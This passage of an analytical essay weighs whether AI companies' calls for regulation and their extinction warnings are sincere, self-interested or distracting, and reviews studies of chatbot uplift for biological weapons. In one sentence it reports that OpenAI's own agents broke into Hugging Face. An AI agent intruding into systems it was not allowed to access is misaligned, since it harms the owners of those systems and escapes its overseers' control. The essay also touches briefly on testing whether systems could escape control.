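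Lehane did not ask for a licensing agency. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the requests, but Lehane's essay mentions a gate only as OpenAI's own practice, a check on Astra before wider use inside the company. A required gate would be close to Altman's 2023 licensing proposal if officials ran it and could block deployment, but much less strict if the company ran it and reported the result.

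He also endorsed four more California bills and admitted that the company had not supported some of them before. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of the four. The company gave up little by endorsing them. One bill regulates AI auditors, another concerns companies that make synthetic genes, and a third creates a process for approving independent assessors. Only the fourth, on protecting children who use companion chatbots, places duties directly on chatbot companies.

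| Date | Who should make the rules | Must the government approve a top model before release? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A new federal agency, with global standards to follow | Yes, above a capability threshold |
| August 2024 | Washington, not the states | No such request |
| May 2025 | Industry can manage without NIST standards | "Disastrous" |
| September 2026 | Congress, with the states acting until it does | No such request in Lehane's essay |

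Altman's 2025 answer on prior approval contradicts his 2023 proposal, and OpenAI's 2026 support for state laws contradicts its 2024 objection to a state regulating frontier models at all. The other changes are mostly differences of scope. For instance, OpenAI has preferred federal rules throughout, and its proposals for binding rules have always targeted the most capable models.

### Evidence, politics or money

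New evidence does not explain Altman's 2025 answer well. In 2023 he argued that the need for a licence would grow as models improved. They improved a great deal over the next two years, so by his own reasoning he should have wanted the licence more. His best defence is that the race with China had become closer, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model in January 2025. But in 2023 he had warned that regulation could help China compete, and he asked for the licence anyway. At the 2025 hearing he cited the race without explaining why it now outweighed the case for a licence.

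Politics is a much better explanation. In 2023 Altman faced senators who were looking for ways to restrain AI, under a president sympathetic to that aim, but by 2025 the committee he faced wanted to win a race, and a new president had revoked his predecessor's AI order. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi guesses that Altman was trying to "represent his business and fit in with the vibes". Altman also had a commercial reason, since a company that sells AI gains from fewer delays. He told Kennedy in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, which made a purely personal profit motive less likely then, but any chief executive has to keep investors and customers.

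The record of 2024 and 2025 suggests that OpenAI wanted light rules, which is not the commercial interest Andreessen described. A company seeking a cartel would have kept asking for licensing, and would hardly have called it disastrous before a committee that might have granted it. The record is better evidence of ordinary lobbying against regulation than of regulatory capture in Stigler's sense.

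All three explanations are plausible for September 2026. OpenAI was responding to a real event, since its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, that summer. The politics had also changed. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written by a former White House staffer, argues that by mid-2026 an executive order on cybersecurity and AI had in effect created an involuntary licensing system. The government had got OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few American companies, he writes, and nobody knew what a company had to do to win approval. A frontier developer in that position would want published rules whether or not it was frightened. Lehane at least disclosed the change of mind and gave a reason for it, which Altman had not done in 2025. OpenAI could strengthen his case by supporting a specific federal bill that would be expensive for it to obey, and by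 continuing to support the bill after the political mood changes.

### Musk and the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published its letter on 22 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules. Altman rejected the idea at the May hearing. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. He argued that tests and audits mattered more than a "calendar clock pause", since nobody knew what would happen when the six months ran out.

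Musk was the most famous signatory. Nevada business records show that he had incorporated xAI on 9 March, two weeks before the letter, although he did not announce the company until July. The opportunism charge against him is that a pause would have held back the leader, OpenAI, which he had co-founded and left, while he hired staff and bought chips for a rival.

Founding xAI did not break the terms of the letter, which allowed laboratories to train models up to the level of GPT-4. xAI's first model, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4 by the company's own account. The pause therefore would not have held Musk's company back, and the charge against him is fair in that he should have told the public about xAI when he signed. His failure to do so is weaker evidence that he doubted the warning, because he had been calling AI a grave danger since 2014, long before he had a competing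 company to protect.

Musk's later conduct is more useful evidence. In August 2024 he said that California should probably pass SB 1047, which OpenAI was fighting and which would have covered xAI's largest models as well as OpenAI's. A founder interested only in his own company would probably have kept quiet. In September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. That post is weak evidence because it didn't commit xAI to anything.

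Musk spent three years building the kind of system he had asked others to pause, and there are at least two possible explanations. He may have wanted a slowdown that applied to everyone and refused to stop alone, or he may have wanted the others to stop first. A pause that bound all the companies would satisfy him in either case, so his support for one doesn't show which explanation is right.

### The researchers who did not change sides

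Marcus also signed the pause letter, but for different reasons than Musk. He told Senator Josh Hawley that he endorsed it "spiritually, not literally", and that he cared less about stopping the training of new models than about stopping their release to a hundred million people without outside review. He wanted something like the process for approving medicines. Yoshua Bengio also signed the letter in 2023 and publicly backed SB 1047 in 2024. Geoffrey Hinton had not signed the letter, but he publicly backed the bill too. Neither Bengio nor Hinton had a company that would gain from the pause or that had to please the Commerce Committee in 2025.

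A critic who infers from Altman's reversal that these researchers are insincere fails the first of the five questions, whether the same speaker said both things. The reversal also doesn't weaken Bengio's argument for regulation, which relies on what AI systems can do and how poorly anyone can control them. The former OpenAI researchers who attacked the SB 1047 letter themselves complained about the inconsistency, so it makes little sense to hold it against them.

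Altman's record does weaken some arguments that independent advocates make. Anyone who told legislators in 2023 that licensing must be workable because the leading company had asked for it lost that support in 2025. Conclusions that depend on a company's unpublished claims about its own models are only as credible as the company, so researchers should say which of their conclusions do. Holding the same view for years doesn't prove it right either, since a person can stay consistent by ignoring new evidence.

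## Extinction warnings as marketing or distraction

Andreessen accused the largest AI companies of using fear to obtain regulation, while critics on the left more often accuse them of using it to avoid regulation. These critics say that talk of extinction advertises how powerful the product is and draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and lost privacy.

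In June 2023, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called extinction talk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that served to "hijack attention" from the problem regulation needs to solve. The editors of *Nature* wrote that month that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* is a scholarly reply to that line. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race for AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a small group of executives dominate the debate.

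Whittaker could be right that extinction warnings distract people even if everyone giving them is sincere.

### The comparison with tobacco

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, published a fuller version of the charge on 17 April 2026. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, by its head of journalism (Kayser-Bril, 2026), begins with a meeting of American cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. The executives decided to ask for more evidence on smoking rather than fight the science directly. "More research is needed" became their mantra, and other industries copied it. Meta and YouTube were still making that argument in a 2026 lawsuit over addictive design.

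AI executives, he writes, instead announce that their tools could one day wipe out civilisation, which even the nuclear industry never said about its reactors. He thinks this protected them from laws on discrimination and deepfakes that politicians were drafting in 2023, because it made present harms look small and suggested that only the makers could control such machines. He points out that the executives who signed the pause letter did not pause. He notes that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised voluntary American rules seconds later, and afterwards pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

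Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the executives noticed the story worked and pushed ahead with it than that they conspired. But his only evidence about AI is the order of events, whereas the cigarette companies' strategy is known from a meeting and what they decided there. He also treats "Big AI" as a single speaker, although Altman rejected the pause letter that Musk signed.

If no earlier industry tried to protect itself by saying its product might kill everyone, AI executives may have found a new tactic, or some of them may believe what they are saying. OpenAI's 2022 lobbying in Brussels for lighter rules on its existing products, which he doesn't mention, is stronger support for his suspicion. It is much closer to the tobacco industry's method, though it does not show that the company later used extinction warnings to get those rules.

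### Readers of headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about AI's present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

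The researchers assigned one group of participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic risk, another to read about immediate harms, and a third to read about benefits. A control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not explain the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

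As one would expect, the extinction headlines increased fears of catastrophe, raising the rating of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted P-value is roughly the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. The correction is needed because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if none were true, three or four would still be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent test by luck.

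| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change against control | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

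Only one of the seven figures supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, though the result fell just short of statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. The third, larger experiment did not reproduce it. Since that experiment had no British participants, the effect could in principle be limited to British people, but chance is the simpler explanation.

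The participants also worried more about immediate harms than about extinction to begin with. Regardless of which headlines they had read, they thought immediate harms were more likely and AI was more capable of causing them.

These results are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes ordinary people stop caring about bias. They are less relevant to Whittaker's complaint, which concerns how regulators and journalists spend their time. A parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between harms, while a participant who rates each harm separately can rate them all highly. The experiments also measured opinions just after participants read a few headlines, not after three years of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human traits to AI, also treats the experiments as evidence against distraction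 in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

Kayser-Bril suggests that politicians and journalists found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias. The opposite seems to be true of the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children moved people most. Politicians may respond differently, but extinction is a poor way to get voters' attention.

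### Laws, grants and searches

Evidence on whether extinction warnings distracted institutions comes mostly from 2023, when the subject first became mainstream. If the warnings crowded out other concerns, the policies that followed should have neglected those concerns. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that talk of hypothetical harms diverts money and legislators' attention, yet she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and electoral interference.

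The British AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the critics' case better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with extinction-related subjects, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms, which is a reasonable division of labour if those processes do address those harms.

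Funders also kept supporting groups that work on AI's present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. It renewed its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute at a higher yearly rate. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on such harms. Grants take months to arrange, though, so some of these decisions may predate the surge in extinction warnings.

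Online attention followed a similar pattern. Critics such as Whittaker and the linguist Emily Bender gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of extinction coverage in spring 2023, and Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics also rose. In a simple statistical model of search data since January 2022, a one-standard-deviation rise in interest in existential risk was associated with a 0.3 fall in interest in copyright and a 0.3 rise in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The model assumes that no hidden factor affects both kinds of search, which is hard to believe in a year when ChatGPT changed public discussion of AI.

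AI critics often doubt that extinction is a real danger, so they see any attention it gets as wasted. This makes environmentalism a less helpful example of a movement that can worry about near and distant dangers at once. Few environmental campaigners complain that warnings about climate tipping points distract from overfishing, but most of them accept that the distant danger is real.

Nearly all of this evidence shows totals rising, so the critics could reply that their concerns still received a smaller share of attention. If public interest in AI tripled while interest in algorithmic bias doubled, bias would receive a smaller share even though its advocates gained followers. The evidence also ends in 2023, before the changes to the AI Act that Kayser-Bril describes. Those changes have a more ordinary explanation, however, because companies that want weaker laws can already use the arguments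 about innovation and red tape that Birhane and colleagues often encountered, and have little need to invoke extinction risk.

Experts also worry about risks emphasized by both sides of the dispute. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The five harms they expected to be most severe over the next five years included dangerous AI capabilities and weapons, as well as false information and the concentration of power.

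### Does fear sell AI?

The marketing charge returned in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argued that awe at AI's power attracts funding, and that a slowdown might give some companies time to increase profits before going public. Critics on the right agreed. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* linked Anthropic's warnings to a share sale that might value it at $2 trillion, but granted that most of the people it attacked were sincere. The former Republican congressman Adam Kinzinger argued in *AI Could Be Dangerous* that Altman's predictions of mass job losses amounted to telling investors that they must not miss out.

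The mechanism is plausible, but none of these critics shows that it works. Swoboda and colleagues examined the claim that talk of existential risk increases investment and found no evidence for it. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for that growth, and it also explains the warnings. No published study appears to isolate the effect of extinction warnings on a company's valuation or sales.

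Such a study would not be difficult to design. Researchers could show corporate buyers the same product with and without a warning from its maker, much as Hoes and Gilardi did with headlines, and ask what they would pay. The Zurich results slightly support the critics, since extinction headlines did make people think AI more capable of catastrophe, but they don't show that people would also think it better at business tasks such as accounting.

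Companies can also raise money without frightening anyone. Yann LeCun, who dismisses the extinction risk, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

The harm that public fear does to AI companies is easier to see. Kinzinger traces much of the public anger at data centres to the industry's own predictions. In thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the pollster David Shor reports that 64 per cent of American voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and that large majorities in both parties want immediate government action. Even so, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters. A company might still risk angering voters later to attract investors now, particularly just before a share sale.

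thezvi argues that the companies cannot be pushing extinction as marketing, because they discourage their own employees from talking about it. He refers to interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, only one of the twelve came from Anthropic, and he had left. That counts somewhat against the charge. But a company that profits from a carefully worded warning by its chief executive could still want to prevent an engineer from saying that the company is reckless. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind dealt with the marketing question more sensibly in her interview by inviting viewers to be suspicious, since a laboratory pays her.

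### Unaffiliated experts

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) called the hype, distraction and regulatory capture theories all "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published on 15 October. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". Alexander has a stake in the debate, since he co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former insiders he cites.

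For expert opinion, Alexander relies mainly on a survey by the research group AI Impacts. He writes that it covered 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, and that over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) narrowly supports that majority, giving the share as 51 per cent of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18 per cent. Alexander adds that 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

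AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in leading AI venues in 2023, and about a tenth replied. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. But if, hypothetically, only a quarter of those who did not reply saw a 10 per cent chance or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 28 per cent, still far more than a marketing campaign by a few companies could easily explain.

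The survey can't support Alexander's stronger claim that outsiders are *just as* concerned as insiders, because it lacks a proper comparison group. AI Impacts thinks employees of the leading companies are probably under-represented, since their employers now publish less. Insiders and outsiders do seem to differ on at least one question. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive AI progress than people at the frontier laboratories. This gap could exist without a marketing campaign, because insiders may know more or because people who expect explosive progress may be more inclined to work at those laboratories.

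Alexander also names individuals, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He is slightly wrong that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, since Hinton worked at Google until 2023, but Hinton left in order to speak freely, which makes marketing an unlikely motive. Alexander's other examples include people who gave up money, and a warning is much better evidence of sincerity when it loses the speaker money than when the speaker is paid to give it. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Coxon, who probably lost millions, insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit, and *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful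 risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

A more recent survey had similar results. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

### Amodei in 2013

Amodei is Alexander's main example of a leader who worried early. Alexander writes that Amodei began discussing the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. He cites a 62-page transcript of Amodei's conversation that October with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit devoted to the danger of superintelligent AI.

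MIRI (2014) confirms the date and lists Amodei as a postdoctoral biophysics researcher at Stanford, but it shows that he was there largely to disagree. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that is told to maximise smiling faces and covers the universe with them instead of making people happy. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student, found this kind of failure implausible. They also thought it would not be too hard to inspect the internal state of an AI built only to answer questions, while Yudkowsky thought such a system would be very hard to build.

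In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Amodei discusses systems that classify images by methods nobody fully understands, and says he is sceptical that an AI using them "would necessarily be dangerous". MIRI's summary covers only the disagreements, so it understates what the participants had in common. Amodei cared enough about AI safety to debate it at length when he had nothing to sell, and he thought people would rally behind it fairly easily. However, Alexander's claim that leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies is too strong, because Amodei was considerably calmer in 2013 than in 2026.

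This doesn't help the marketing theory much. An obvious alternative explanation for the change is that the systems under discussion were mostly hypothetical in 2013, and by 2026 Amodei was building them. His views in between are also closer to his later ones. In a 2017 podcast, when he worked at OpenAI, he worried about how to get rival organisations to cooperate on safety. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. If Hedley remembers correctly, at least one executive in a private meeting saw the safety plan as an obstacle to business.

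Altman also warned early, writing on his blog in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His later reversals on regulation make his account of his own motives less reliable, but he had no AI product to advertise at the time.

Anthropic's restricted release of its model Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 raises the suspicion again, since calling a model too dangerous for general sale can also make people want it. Holding a model back reduces sales, at least for a while, but scarcity can be good publicity, so the decision is consistent with either safety or marketing as the motive. Amodei's past is a modest reason to believe the safety explanation. By Alexander's account, he constantly insisted at OpenAI that the company's work was too dangerous to release, long before he had his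 own company to promote.

### Sincere and convenient

Alexander's argument that the plots would be stupid is the weakest of the three, because companies do adopt foolish strategies. It also depends on which audience the company wants to please, since a warning that alarms voters may impress investors, and an executive may not have thought about voters at all.

His first two arguments seriously weaken the charge that the warnings are invented, and the marketing theory does not easily explain people who warned before they had a product or gave up a fortune to do so. But the arguments don't show that the companies gain nothing. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose argument Swoboda and colleagues discuss, says that technology companies use the subject to present themselves as safety-minded and so deflect pressure over present harms. This seems a likelier benefit than hype, since a company that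 sells itself as careful needs customers to believe there is a danger. A company can benefit in this way even if its chief executive sincerely believes the warnings.

The Contrarian argues, more subtly, that the more people discuss what an AI might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do now. Some warnings do have this effect, particularly those that describe AI as an outside force. Coxon's warning did not, since he accused two named companies of gambling with people's lives.

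Evidence that a company uses extinction as a distraction would be a case where it cites future dangers as a reason to delay rules on present ones. Kayser-Bril's closest example is von der Leyen, who does not run an AI company. OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 is evidence against this, at least on one issue, because Lehane combined his call for rules on the most powerful models with support for California's bill on children and companion chatbots.

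## The move from extinction to biological weapons

In July 2023, two months after signing the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that he most wanted to discuss a nearer danger. He feared that AI would soon help people without expert training carry out large biological attacks. The risk of biological weapons has been one of the main arguments for AI rules ever since, and California's SB 1047 listed such weapons among its harms.

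The change of subject invites the charge that advocates chose biological weapons because legislators found extinction far-fetched but could easily picture an epidemic. It also invites the charge that they used this fear to restrict openly released models, which anyone can download and modify. A company can block dangerous questions to a chatbot it runs, but it can't stop people from removing the safeguards on a model they have downloaded. Restrictions on open release would also benefit companies that sell access to closed models, including Anthropic.

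### What came first

Fear of engineered disease entered the debate alongside fear of extinction, not as a substitute for it. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book widely read among effective altruists, treated AI and engineered pandemics as separate dangers, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in ten from AI and one in thirty from an engineered pandemic. In 2022, scientists at a drug company reported that software for designing medicines could also propose toxic chemicals. Warnings about language models followed in early 2023. Jason Matheny, the head of the policy research organisation RAND, raised concerns like Amodei's in Senate testimony on 8 March, two weeks before the pause letter and almost three months before the extinction statement.

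Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. He described bias, misinformation and loss of privacy as already present. In two to three years, he said, people might misuse AI for large-scale destruction, particularly through biology. Later, highly autonomous systems might threaten humanity as a whole. He said this last danger might sound like science fiction but was "at least potentially real".

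Amodei then explained that he would concentrate on the middle group because long-term risks were abstract and distant, which made them hard to approach through policy. He said it might be best to address more imminent risks "that serve as practice for them". This explanation is the best evidence for the first part of the charge, because in it Amodei admits that he chose the subject partly for its usefulness with legislators. But he gave the explanation to the legislators himself, in a public document, which is the best evidence against calling the choice a bait-and-switch.

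He also disclosed the rest of his programme. He wanted every new model to pass safety tests before release, and suggested that the tests could also check whether a system might escape control. He said the rules might slow AI development substantially. He listed "uncontrolled release" beside cybertheft as a way for models to leave the country, and warned that attackers could repurpose open models if powerful enough ones became available. Anyone who read all six pages could see that his proposals would affect open developers.

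People who only followed the news got a narrower message. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) mentioned the longer-term risks to humanity, but Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) described a hearing preoccupied with biological attack. According to The Washington Times (2023), Senator Richard Blumenthal also shortened the forecast, telling the witnesses that some of them expected the worst biological dangers in two years and that it might take less.

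The forecast relied on evidence that was not public. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether its models could supply knowledge that attackers lack. Amodei said the models could do so only "incompletely and unreliably". He said that extrapolating their progress suggested a substantial risk that they would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years unless developers added safeguards, and he offered senators private briefings. That November, Anthropic declined to tell Semafor more about the experiments for its article *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*.

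### The citations behind a policy paper

In autumn 2023, the anonymous blogger 1a3orn made a detailed case for the second part of the charge in *Propaganda or Science*. The blogger followed every citation about biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI arguing that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly.

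The blogger looked for evidence of uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task compared with other tools such as web search. The blogger also looked for evidence that missing knowledge is what stops people from making biological weapons. If the obstacle is instead equipment, materials or practical skill, a chatbot that supplies knowledge adds little danger.

None of the cited works supplied good evidence of either. In the most frequently cited experiment, students without scientific training questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic and got alarming answers. But the researchers had no comparison group using only a search engine, so they could not tell whether the chatbots had helped. A second experiment, apparently by the same team, had the same flaw. The blogger thought Anthropic's statements were the best evidence in the paper, though nobody outside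 the company could check them.

The blogger also found that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, had supported most of the chain.

| Work | Recipient | Grants the blogger counted |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment with students | SecureBio, which employed two of the authors | About $1.4 million |
| Overview of AI and biological misuse | The author | $77,000 |
| Statement from a meeting on biosecurity and AI | Helena, apparently the parent think tank | $500,000 |
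| Report on catastrophic AI risks, which cited the student experiment | Center for AI Safety | At least $4 million |
| The policy paper | Centre for the Governance of AI | At least $5 million |

The grants in the table add up to about $11 million, less than the "tens of millions" the blogger mentioned, though two of the figures are minimums. Most of the money went to organisations that also did other work. The blogger suggested that Open Philanthropy might have funded honest research that unfortunately lacked control groups, or might have got the footnotes it wanted to support a ban on open models. The blogger suspected the truth could lie in between.

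The grants were public, so the charge of a hidden funding network would need more evidence. Commenters on the essay pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded research arguing that AI contributes little to biological risk. It had funded the Future of Humanity Institute too, which employed a researcher whose paper the blogger praised for making a similar argument. Open Philanthropy could still have biased the field by choosing people who already shared its worries, as one of Wei's interviewees said industry can do. That would explain why so many of the papers reached the same conclusion, and it would give readers a good reason to check the experiments, as 1a3orn did.

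### Concessions and hedges

A co-author of the second experiment replied below the essay, conceding that a comparison group using Google would have made the study much more rigorous and saying that the team had considered one but decided against it. The co-author also agreed that the paper did not show that existing open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but maintained that future ones would. In a revised version of the paper, the team wrote that extra training on virology papers had taught the model nothing, and 1a3orn complained that no experiment in the paper supported this.

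The blogger also conceded that the essay should have given more attention to the difference between current and future models. The policy paper stated in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were already too risky. The paper on the second experiment had not proposed a ban either. It proposed making developers liable for catastrophes and requiring them to carry insurance. 1a3orn replied that this would amount to a ban, which is plausible for developers who give a model away and have no revenue to pay the premiums.

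The overview of AI and biological misuse called it an open question how much better chatbots were than search engines at teaching dangerous subjects, and described the risks as "still largely speculative". Some who cited this literature left out these caveats. The Center for AI Safety, citing the student experiment, wrote that chatbots could give step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens. This went beyond the evidence, because the students had not tried to follow any instructions. Newspapers and magazines went at least as far. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) collected headlines, including one in Vox warning that ChatGPT could make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy".

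### Tests with a comparison group

Two studies published in January 2024 had the control groups that earlier ones lacked. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers and write a plan. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. Experts in biology and security judged none of the plans workable, and chatbot access made no statistically significant difference to the scores. Mouton and colleagues worked at RAND, whose head had warned of the danger the year before, so their result was not simply the one their employer might have wanted.

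But the comparison group had only four teams, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers acknowledged that differences in the teams' skills probably mattered more than the chatbots, yet they announced that language models did not increase the risk of an attack. Walsh (2024) thought this might be an overstatement because the study had tested only planning. People raising the alarm were therefore not the only ones who may have overstated their case.

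OpenAI's study gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students access to the internet, and a random half of each group also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' scores by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) called this "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. A company using fear to advertise its model could have made much more of those numbers. Within days of a similar post about RAND's study, a post on a forum popular with AI safety researchers publicised OpenAI's under the title *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, which was more reassuring than OpenAI's own conclusion.

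By December 2024 the sceptics had a strong case. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concerns, and recommended studying every stage of making and using a harmful agent, much as 1a3orn had. Researchers were already moving from written plans to practical work. In July 2024, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory began assessing how GPT-4o could help with laboratory tasks, according to *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024). *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with ten novices that hinted at some benefit from AI but was too small to establish one.

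The largest test so far is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

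On the main measure, four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks. The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

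Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

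The trial took place as the two to three years in Amodei's forecast began to run out, and it tests the alarming reading of that forecast fairly directly. AI without filters did not supply everything a novice lacked. However, his forecast was about knowledge, and the participants also lacked practical skill. He had claimed only a substantial risk, and his forecast ran until mid-2026. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case, since newer models and more practised users might do better.

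The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The published main result is of little use to anyone trying to frighten legislators, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that funders with a stake in the outcome get only the answers they want.

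### The developers' thresholds

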